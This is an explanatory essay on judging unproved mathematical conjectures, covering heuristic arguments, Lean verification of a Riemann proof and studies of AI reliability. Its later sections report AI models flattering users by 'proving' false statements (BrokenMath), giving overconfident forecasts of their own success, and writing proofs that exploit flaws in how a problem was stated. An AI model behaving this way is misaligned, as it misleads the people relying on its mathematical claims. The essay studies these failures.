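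Christiano and colleagues want a program that takes a statement and a set of arguments and returns a best guess based on them. Its estimates should be consistent with proofs and unaffected by irrelevant arguments, and its estimate for a sum should equal the sum of its estimates for the parts. These conditions are harder to meet than they look. Suppose the program always guesses the midpoint of the provable range, and that A and B are each 0 or 1 but too complicated to analyse. It then estimates each of AB, A(1 − B), (1 − A)B and (1 − A)(1 − B) at 1/2. These estimates add up to 2, although the quantities themselves always add up to 1.

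When they wrote, they knew of no program that met all their conditions. They also expected that valid arguments would sometimes make an estimate worse. *Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators* (2024) adds the condition that a program should not be able to predict its own errors.

Christiano and colleagues sampled a list of 105 unsolved problems in number theory and thought they could find a convincing argument of this kind for more than three quarters of them. They warn against taking the figure too seriously, because without a formal standard they could not measure how often equally convincing arguments support false statements. Such arguments have had some successes. According to *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024), Paul Erdős and Stanisław Ulam gave one for Fermat's Last Theorem in 1971, more than twenty years before Andrew Wiles proved it.

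### Coincidences in circuits

In 2025 Eric Neyman tried to turn Gowers's principle into a precise conjecture. The Alignment Research Center's *A computational no-coincidence principle* states it for reversible circuits, which map strings of bits to strings of the same length and never send two inputs to the same output. For strings of 3n bits, the coincidence is that no input ending in n zeros produces an output ending in n zeros.

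For n = 10, the strings have 30 bits, and 2²⁰ inputs, or about a million, end in ten zeros. If the circuit scrambles its inputs thoroughly, each of these has a 1 in 1,024 chance of producing an output that ends in ten zeros, so about 1,024 of them should. The chance that none does is about e⁻¹⁰²⁴, or 10⁻⁴⁴⁵. Yet none does if the circuit flips every bit, because that turns the final zeros into ones.

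Neyman conjectures that every circuit with the property has it for a reason that someone can write down briefly. More exactly, the conjecture is that there is a fast checking program that reads a circuit and a short piece of text. For every circuit with the property, some text makes the program accept, but for 99 per cent of random circuits no text does. If the figure were 100 per cent, the conjecture would be equivalent to NP = coNP, a much stronger claim that most complexity theorists reject. NP = coNP would mean that whenever a puzzle with easily checked solutions has none, there is a short, easily checked proof that it has none.

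*Amplifying the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture* (2025) proves that an additional assumption would strengthen Neyman's conjecture. The Alignment Research Center wants such a principle because it would support the hope that the behaviour of trained neural networks always has an explanation. In *Competing with sampling*, the organisation says it moved on in 2025 to the more concrete goal of understanding a network's outputs better than random sampling allows.

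Some coincidences need no explanation because there are so many opportunities for them. Jacob Hilton suggests counting the bits needed to describe a coincidence. Ten bits can pick out any of 1,024 possible coincidences, and if each has a 1 per cent chance, about ten should happen by luck. Gowers's example is a run of six 9s within the first 770 digits of π. The chance of a run of six equal digits that early is about 1 in 150, which is surprising but not enough to demand an explanation, as Gowers also thinks.

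Neyman thinks his conjecture is probably true but impossible to prove or refute from the usual axioms of mathematics, because nobody could rule out that some circuit has the property purely by chance. Goldbach's conjecture might be similar, since it may be true for no particular reason, although its failure would need one. Gowers credits Don Zagier with observing that many problems in number theory are hard because solving them means proving that what everyone expects to happen does happen.

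### True without a proof

The Goldbach search therefore supports the conjecture's truth better than its provability. Pruss (2017), in *Numerical experimentation and truth in mathematics*, illustrates the difference with a sentence like the one Kurt Gödel constructed, which amounts to "no proof of this sentence exists". One can number all possible proofs and check, one at a time, that each does not prove the sentence. If the sentence is true, every check succeeds, and each result is provable. But no proof can show that they all succeed, because it would also prove the sentence.

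The checked cases of Goldbach's conjecture give some support to its provability, but Pruss thinks the best way to argue for this is to argue first for the conjecture's truth. The cases make it likely that the conjecture is true, and if it is true, there is a decent chance, though nobody knows how large, that someone can prove it. If someone has a credence of 0.99 in the conjecture and gives it a 0.8 chance of being provable if true, their credence that it is provable should be only about 0.79.

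Someone who risks £9 to win £1 by betting that a conjecture is true loses the £9 if a counterexample turns up, but collects the £1 only if somebody finds a proof. If the conjecture is true but unprovable, nobody will ever settle the bet.

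## How far to trust AI systems on unproved mathematics

The betting market that Garrabrant and colleagues designed is too slow to run, but anyone can ask an AI system about a conjecture. The answer may be a credence, a proof in ordinary language or a file of Lean code. The user has to judge whether the statement is true, whether the proof is correct, and whether the formal version matches what the person who posed the problem meant. A system's good record on one of these is weak evidence that it will do well on the others. For example, a model that writes excellent Lean code may still give an unreliable credence for Goldbach's conjecture.

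### How often AI proofs are wrong

Measuring an AI system's error rate requires checking a known number of its proofs. In December 2025 Tony Feng and colleagues at Google DeepMind ran an agent based on Gemini on 700 Erdős problems that a public database listed as open. After an automatic filter had discarded the weakest answers, experts graded 200 of the rest and found 137 (68.5 per cent) fundamentally flawed. The other 63 were valid, but 50 of these answered a question that Erdős had not meant, often a trivial one. Of the remaining 13, five seemed to be new and eight were already in the literature, according to *From Solvers to Research* (2026).

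In the First Proof project, research mathematicians test AI systems on questions whose answers they have found but not published. Abouzaid, Blumberg and colleagues (2026), in *First Proof*, released ten of these questions in February for anyone to try. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* reports that an internal OpenAI model solved about five and that most assessors credited Google's agent with six. For the stricter second batch, Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues (2026), in *First Proof Second Batch*, ran four systems themselves and recruited 30 experts to referee the 39 solutions, with at least two referees for each. A third batch followed in October.

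| Batch | System | Correct solutions |
|---|---|---|
| June | ProofCouncil | 6 of 10 |
| June | GPT-5.5 Pro | 4 of 9 |
| October | ProofCouncil | 9 of 10 |
| October | GPT-6 Astra | 7 of 10 |
| October | MerLean | 4 of 10 |
| October | Siege, with Claude Opus 5.5 | 3 of 10 |
| October | Humanize | 0 of 10 |

The June figures come from *ProofCouncil* (2026), which describes an agent that calls public models many times. The October figures come from *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (2026). The June problems were harder for AI than a typical question, because the organisers had first confirmed that several other models could not solve them in 30 minutes.

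Siege submitted answers to only five of the October problems and got three right. Declining to answer made sense because solutions scored between −1 and 1 and a blank scored 0. If a wrong proof loses as many points as a right one gains, submitting raises the expected score only when the chance of being right is above one half. Most users would like the same behaviour, since a wrong proof wastes more of their time than no proof.

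The errors tend to be where they are hardest to spot. Abouzaid and colleagues' referees noticed that the AI solutions worked through routine steps meticulously but glossed over the most difficult ones, sometimes citing papers that did not contain the result. *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (2026) looked at 16 of the June solutions whose referees agreed that they were either seriously flawed or essentially flawless. The 13 flawed ones contained only 24 errors in total. A reader who spot-checks the easy steps of such a proof will probably find nothing wrong.

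OpenAI's release of 722 manuscripts on 6 October looks far more reliable. The company has withdrawn only three (0.4 per cent), all because of one sign error, but the true error rate could be higher because nobody has refereed the whole collection. About 45 per cent of the manuscripts came with Lean code, but none of the withdrawn ones did. Xena points out that for about 38 of the 290 theorems with code, the code does not state the manuscript's main result. One manuscript announces a proof of Lech's conjecture, an algebra problem open since 1960, but the main theorem in its Lean file is only a corollary from the paper.

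### A valid proof of the wrong statement

Jenne, Brown and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Selected Breakthroughs*, drew 200 conjectures at random from recent mathematics papers instead of choosing promising ones, as is usual. They gave each to GPT-5.6 Sol, then passed whatever it left unresolved to GPT-5.6 Sol Pro and finally to GPT-6 Astra Pro. The models proposed 70 counterexamples and 55 proofs. When a fresh copy of the same model reviewed these, 84 per cent passed, so about 20 failed. No human expert checked the ones that passed.

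Many of the counterexamples were suspiciously simple, such as a network with a single point or a group with a single element. Some answers added that the counterexample refuted the conjecture "exactly as stated" and then listed amendments that would rule it out. The author of the conjecture had probably meant one of those amendments. A refutation like this is correct and may help the author fix the wording, but it provides almost no evidence about whether the intended conjecture is true.

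Lean checks a proof only against the statement it is given, so a proof can pass even when that statement omits a condition the problem needs. Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026), in *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, had ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra attempt open problems in geometric analysis and obtained formal proofs for 11 that were open at the start. Two of the 11 proofs exploited the absence of conditions from the problem as written. In one case, the wording allowed a constant to be zero, so the equation imposed no condition.

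Khaitan and colleagues then had one model translate each Lean statement back into English, without access to the original, and another compare the result with the source. In earlier drafts, this check found a theorem that had lost one of its conclusions and another that lacked a change of scale, which could have made an assumption impossible to satisfy. Because Mathlib does not yet have the definitions to state some geometric facts fully, several of the harder proofs take those facts as assumptions, and Lean guarantees their conclusions only if the assumptions hold.

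Another safeguard is to formalise easier, related statements along with the problem itself. *Formal Conjectures* (2026), a public collection of open problems in Lean, includes special cases whose answers mathematicians already know. If a computer disproves a special case known to be true, a definition is probably wrong. A surprisingly quick proof of a long-standing conjecture is a similar warning sign.

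### Four checks on the Riemann proof

The Lean and Mathlib communities certified the Riemann proof by answering four questions that Xena had set out earlier that month. Some of these questions take far more work to answer than others.

A reader needs to check that the formal statement matches the theorem. The formal statement of the Riemann hypothesis takes only a few lines. Every zero of zeta must have real part 1/2, except −2, −4, −6 and so on. The statement also excludes the point s = 1, where zeta is infinite, because Lean requires every function to have a value everywhere and Mathlib assigns an arbitrary one there.

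Few formal statements are so short. A recent Lean version of the Hodge conjecture, another Millennium problem, needs over 10,000 lines of new definitions. The company Axiom has formally proved the classification of finite simple groups, but its statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions that, as far as Xena could find out, no human had carefully checked. Xena considers the existence of the proof the best evidence that the statement is right. This is reasonable for a known theorem, because a careless version of such a complicated statement would probably be false and so impossible to prove. The same argument is much weaker for an open conjecture, because the conjecture may be false even when stated correctly.

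Checking that a very large formal proof compiles can be hard. The Xena post describes running out of memory on Anthropic's 13-million-line formalisation of Fermat's Last Theorem and having to borrow a machine with 96 processor cores. *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) reports that the proof compiled without errors on the day of its release.

The code could prove something that only looks like that statement, because a file can redefine a symbol so that a hard theorem becomes trivial. To rule this out, volunteers wrote a separate file that imports only Mathlib and states the hypothesis, and the two comparison tools used that file as the standard. Sutherland also found that the copy of Mathlib used for the proof matched the official one byte for byte.

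Comparing statements in this way sometimes changes a result. Adamczewski ran two such tools on the 147 OEIS conjectures that Claude Opus 4.8 had settled. The stricter tool rejected five proofs because their formal statements had an unusual defect, and accepted two others that the first tool had run out of resources to check, which reduced the total to 144.

A separately written checker called nanoda accepted the Riemann proof as valid after 28 minutes on 80 processor threads. Another, con-leche, accepted the proof's 1,468,418 definitions and theorems in just over three minutes. Older versions of two checkers gave no verdict because they did not support one construction in the proof, not because they found a mistake.

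These precautions are needed because proof checkers can have bugs. In 2026 AI models became very good at finding bugs, and according to Breitner, who wrote con-leche, people found a number of bugs in Lean's kernel and the other checkers. A year earlier, some proofs in the paper on the AI system DeepSeek-Prover V2 had turned out to be invalid, according to a participant in *Standards for Lean proofs of unsolved problems* (Rute, 2025), a discussion among Lean users. A bug in an old version of Lean sometimes let a failed command close a step without warning. Listing the axioms used would have exposed the problem. Breitner has not seen an AI agent exploit such a bug without being asked to.

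### What remains to doubt

Con-leche and one other checker, con-ron, come with formal proofs that they can never accept a false theorem, provided that set theory is consistent. The Riemann proof could therefore be wrong only if the checkers shared a flaw that those proofs don't cover, or if set theory were inconsistent. Suppose someone had a credence of 0.9 in the hypothesis beforehand, and makes the very cautious assumption that proofs of true statements are at least a thousand times as likely to pass all these tests as "proofs" of false ones. Their odds rise from 9:1 to at least 9,000:1, a credence above 0.9998.

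Other doubts concern what people have learned from the proof. Quanta Magazine quotes the number theorist Maksym Radziwiłł, who found "nonsensical statements" in Alpöge's four-page summary and objected that the proof does not answer "why?" This is a serious complaint about the proof as mathematics, but it gives no reason to think a zero lies off the line. The name "generalized Riemann hypothesis" could also mislead. Sutherland notes that here it covers only Dirichlet L-functions, so a result that needs the hypothesis for a wider family is still unproved.

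A written proof can also differ from the Lean proof that accompanies it. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) show in *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation* that OpenAI's formal proof about the Navier–Stokes equations does not follow the argument in the accompanying paper. The theorem still holds, but a reader who relies on a particular step of the paper cannot assume that Lean has checked it. They also prove that no computer program can be guaranteed to resolve every ambiguity in mathematical prose. This is a worst-case result, and an expert can still read a single short statement correctly.

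In Proofs and Prompts' *Human skepticism and formal verification* (2026), Benjamin Friedman, a mathematician in Montreal, says that he believes results verified in Lean, but that believing them is "basically an appeal to authority". That is true for almost everyone, but so is believing most published proofs, which few people besides the referees check. Anyone with a large enough computer can at least repeat the check of a Lean proof. *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) lists theorems that programs like Lean have checked, including the four-colour theorem and the Kepler conjecture on packing spheres.

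### Proofs of false statements

Without a formal proof, the user may be relying on a model that tends to agree with them. Petrov, Dekoninck and Vechev (2025), in *BrokenMath*, tested for this with 501 false statements. They used a model to turn problems from 2025 mathematics competitions into plausible but false versions, which a former olympiad medallist reviewed. For example, one original problem asks for a proof that a certain polynomial has a non-real root, and the altered version asks for a proof that all its roots are real.

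They then asked eleven models to prove the false statements. GPT-5 did best, but still produced a "proof" 28.5 per cent of the time, compared with 33.1 per cent for Gemini 3 Pro and 70.1 per cent for DeepSeek-V3.1. Another model classified the answers, and its labels matched human labels in 95 per cent of a sample of 240.

The models were usually more likely to accept a false statement when they could not solve the true version of the problem. On the questions that called for a proof, GPT-5 accepted the false statement 21 per cent of the time when it could solve the true version and 47 per cent when it could not. The second figure is more relevant to open conjectures, because nobody has solved them.

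The wording of the request mattered a great deal. When Petrov and colleagues asked a small model, Qwen3-4B, to prove false statements, it "proved" 55.5 per cent of them. When they asked it to prove the opposite of each statement, it tried to do so 97.7 per cent of the time. Telling models to check a statement before proving it helped, and cut the share of false statements that DeepSeek "proved" by 34.4 percentage points. Further training on 13,000 good examples helped Qwen3-4B much less, lowering its share from 55.5 to 50.9 per cent. Asking for 16 answers, each with a stated confidence, and keeping the most or the least confident one also helped little.

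Newer models do much better on a harder test. *Beyond Benchmarks* (Dekoninck, Jovanović and colleagues, 2026) describes BrokenArXiv, a test that since August 2026 has used statements refuted by recent research papers, many of them real conjectures. GPT-6.1 Sol did not claim to have proved any of the statements in the August set. In a companion test of questions with a definite answer, it labelled all its wrong answers as guesses. The open-weight model Kimi K3.1 Pro still claimed some false proofs.

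The improvement is large, but the two tests are not directly comparable. BrokenArXiv asks a model to "try to prove" each claim, which makes it easier for the model to say it could not. Its current monthly sets contain 163 claims in total, so August's probably had about 50. A model that fails on 2 per cent of such claims would still have a better than one-in-three chance of making no mistakes on 50. A model that doubted everything would also get a perfect score on a list of false claims, so its success on true statements matters as well.

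### How much a model's confidence is worth

Khaitan and colleagues' study comes closest to testing AI confidence about open problems. On 12 August 2026 they had ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra list 100 open problems in geometric analysis and estimate its probability of settling each, which had to be at least 50%. The model then worked on the problems until 1 September. Eight had already been settled before the forecasts, including five that the model had described as open. The researchers excluded these eight and five others with faulty wording, leaving 87.

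The stated probabilities averaged 0.617, so about 54 of the problems should have been solved. The model solved nine.

| Stated chance of success | Problems | Average stated chance | Share solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50–0.59 | 42 | 0.525 | 4.8% |
| 0.60–0.69 | 19 | 0.621 | 5.3% |
| 0.70–0.79 | 17 | 0.724 | 17.6% |
| 0.80–0.89 | 8 | 0.825 | 37.5% |
| 0.90–0.99 | 1 | 0.900 | 0% |

They measured this with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 for a solved problem, 0 for an unsolved one). Lower scores are better. The model scored 0.351. Always saying 0.5 would have scored 0.25, and always saying 0.1 would have scored 0.093.

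The order of the probabilities was still informative. A randomly chosen solved problem had a higher stated probability than a randomly chosen unsolved one about 71 per cent of the time. The model solved four of the 17 problems to which it gave a probability of at least 0.75, and five of the other 70. Someone with a limited budget would have done well to start with the highest-ranked problems, without taking the probabilities at face value.

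Part of the overconfidence probably came from how the list was made. A model that selects the problems it rates highly from a large set will select a disproportionate number that it has overrated. The tested model's probabilities might have been more accurate on a list that someone else had chosen. The study tested only one model, so it cannot show whether GPT-6 Astra or Claude would do better.

Training can improve calibration on questions with known answers. Mehul Damani and colleagues (2025) trained a model to give an answer together with a probability q that it is right. A right answer scores 1 − (1 − q)², and a wrong one scores −q². Suppose the model has a 60 per cent chance of being right. Reporting q = 1 then scores 0.20 on average, while reporting q = 0.6 scores 0.36, the maximum. The usual method, which rewards only the right answer, gives an average of 0.60 whatever confidence the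 model reports, so it does not encourage accurate confidence reports. Damani and colleagues found that their reward made the model much better calibrated without making it less accurate.

This reward requires an answer key, which an open conjecture lacks until somebody settles it. A model therefore has to apply habits it learned on questions with known answers.

### A test for credences in open conjectures

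Problems with known answers are a poor substitute for open conjectures, because a model can often work out or remember the answer. Its credence then moves close to 0 or 1, as the bettor's did after dividing 1,000,003 by every prime below 1,000. Judging an open conjecture instead requires weighing the checked cases, the random model and the record of similar claims when no proof is within reach. A model's forecasts of its own success at proving conjectures don't measure this ability either, because it could reasonably give Goldbach's conjecture a credence of 0.999 and its own chance of proving it 0.001.

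A proper test would start from a fixed list of conjectures stated in Lean, and several such lists already exist. Adamczewski's has 492 conjectures from the OEIS, and Adamczewski and Bloom chose 68 open Erdős problems in advance. On a recorded date, each model would estimate the probabilities that each conjecture will be proved, refuted, or still open at a set deadline, with the three adding up to 1. At the deadline, each forecast would get a logarithmic score.

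The third outcome, neither proof nor refutation, is included because the conjectures that get settled are not a fair sample, as the OEIS results showed. Suppose a model gives 0.20 to a proof, 0.06 to a refutation and 0.74 to neither. These figures imply that, if the conjecture is settled in time, the probability of a proof is 0.20/0.26, or 77 per cent. One can compare that figure with the results for all the settled conjectures, but this would not test the model's estimates for conjectures that stay open.

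The scores need a baseline for comparison. The simplest would give every settled conjecture the same chance of being true, about 0.76 based on the OEIS record. A better forecaster might give exact formulas a higher chance, since they are usually true and other claims are true less often. If half of the settled conjectures were exact formulas, and 95 per cent of the formulas and 57 per cent of the rest were true, a forecaster who knew these rates would gain about 0.11 per conjecture over the baseline on the logarithmic score. Distinguishing this gain from luck with reasonable confidence would require about 56 settled conjectures.

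That many may not take long to collect. Adamczewski estimates that raising the budget from $50 to $200 per attempt would let the best models settle 69 more of the 492, for a total of about 216 instead of 147. A list published today would have to leave out those already settled, and anyone running the test would have to record the models' probabilities before the $200 attempts began. No results of such a test seem to have appeared by early December 2026.

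### A good answer about a conjecture checked to 10¹²

Until then, a user can judge an AI system's credence by the reasons the system gives for it. For example, Euler conjectured that every number of the form 8n + 3, for n positive, is a square plus twice a prime. If someone had checked this up to 10¹², a good answer would begin with that search and say who did it, whether it covered every number in the range, and whether anyone had repeated it.

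It would then consider where a failure would be likely. For m = 1,003, subtracting each odd square below m and halving the result gives 16 candidates, of which four (137, 281, 389 and 461) are prime. A random model corrected for small divisors, like the one for Goldbach's conjecture, also predicts about four. For a typical m near 10¹², there are 500,000 candidates, and the model predicts that about 38,000 are prime. For some m, small primes divide more of the candidates than usual, but even then several thousand should be prime. A failure by chance would therefore almost certainly have turned up below a million.

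Goldbach once proposed a related conjecture, that every odd number is a prime plus twice a square, with 1 counted as a prime. It fails for two fairly small numbers, 5,777 and 5,993, but nobody has found another exception.

The answer should also say what kind of structure could make the model fail. If m were a square y², then m − x² would factor as (y − x)(y + x), and the candidates would hardly ever be prime. But an odd square always leaves remainder 1 when divided by 8, so no number of the form 8n + 3 is a square.

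The OEIS conjectures give a prior of about 3/4, which rises to 0.93 after a search up to a trillion finds no counterexample. A higher credence of about 0.99 would be reasonable for Euler's conjecture, because the random model makes a late failure so unlikely. Nearly all the remaining doubt is about some unnoticed structure in the primes, so the answer should add that searching up to 10¹³ would hardly change the credence. Comparing the predicted and actual numbers of representations for large m would be more useful, and a close match could raise the credence to 0.999.

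The same steps lead to the opposite conclusion for the claim that |M(x)|, the size of the Mertens function, stays below 0.6√x for every x above 200. Hurst has proved this false by showing that |M(x)| exceeds 1.8√x somewhere. This can happen because M(x) is a sum of waves that can line up at enormous values of x. Yet computers have confirmed the 0.6√x bound up to 10¹⁶, ten thousand times as far as the other claim has been checked. An answer that gave both claims a probability of 0.99 because both had passed so many cases would be badly wrong about this one.

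### When an AI finds no counterexample

AI systems can search for counterexamples in many more ways than a program that checks numbers in order, but a failed search supports a conjecture only to the extent that the search was likely to find a counterexample if the conjecture were false. Suppose a quarter of a certain kind of conjecture is false, and an AI system finds a counterexample to 30 per cent of the false ones. S, the probability that the search fails when the conjecture is false, is then 0.7, and a failed search raises the probability that a conjecture is true from 0.75 to 0.81.

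The system has often been looking for a proof as well. If it would also have proved 30 per cent of the true conjectures, then finding neither a proof nor a counterexample leaves the probability at exactly 0.75. The failure shows that the problem is hard, but not whether the conjecture is true.

Jenne and colleagues' results give some idea of how much one attempt can miss. GPT-5.6 Sol left 118 of the 200 conjectures unresolved, and the two later attempts with stronger models proposed counterexamples to 21 of those and proofs of 22. Adamczewski found that the share of conjectures settled rose by roughly ten percentage points for each tenfold increase in spending, with no sign of levelling off. Failure on a small budget is therefore weak evidence about what an AI system would find on a larger one.

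A failed search should also count for little if the user asked only for a proof, since the BrokenMath results suggest that a model may then never seriously consider that the statement is false. Repeating the same search adds little if every run has the same blind spot, as the six runs on the bunkbed conjecture did. The system should supply the code it ran and the range it covered, because "no counterexample found" could mean that it checked ten cases or ten billion.

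One can estimate S directly by running the same search on conjectures already known to be false. The refuted claims in BrokenArXiv would suit this purpose, provided the model has not seen the papers that refuted them. If the search finds counterexamples to 60 out of 100, S is about 0.4 for claims of that kind. S is probably higher for a conjecture that is still open, because somebody has already managed to refute every claim on such a list.
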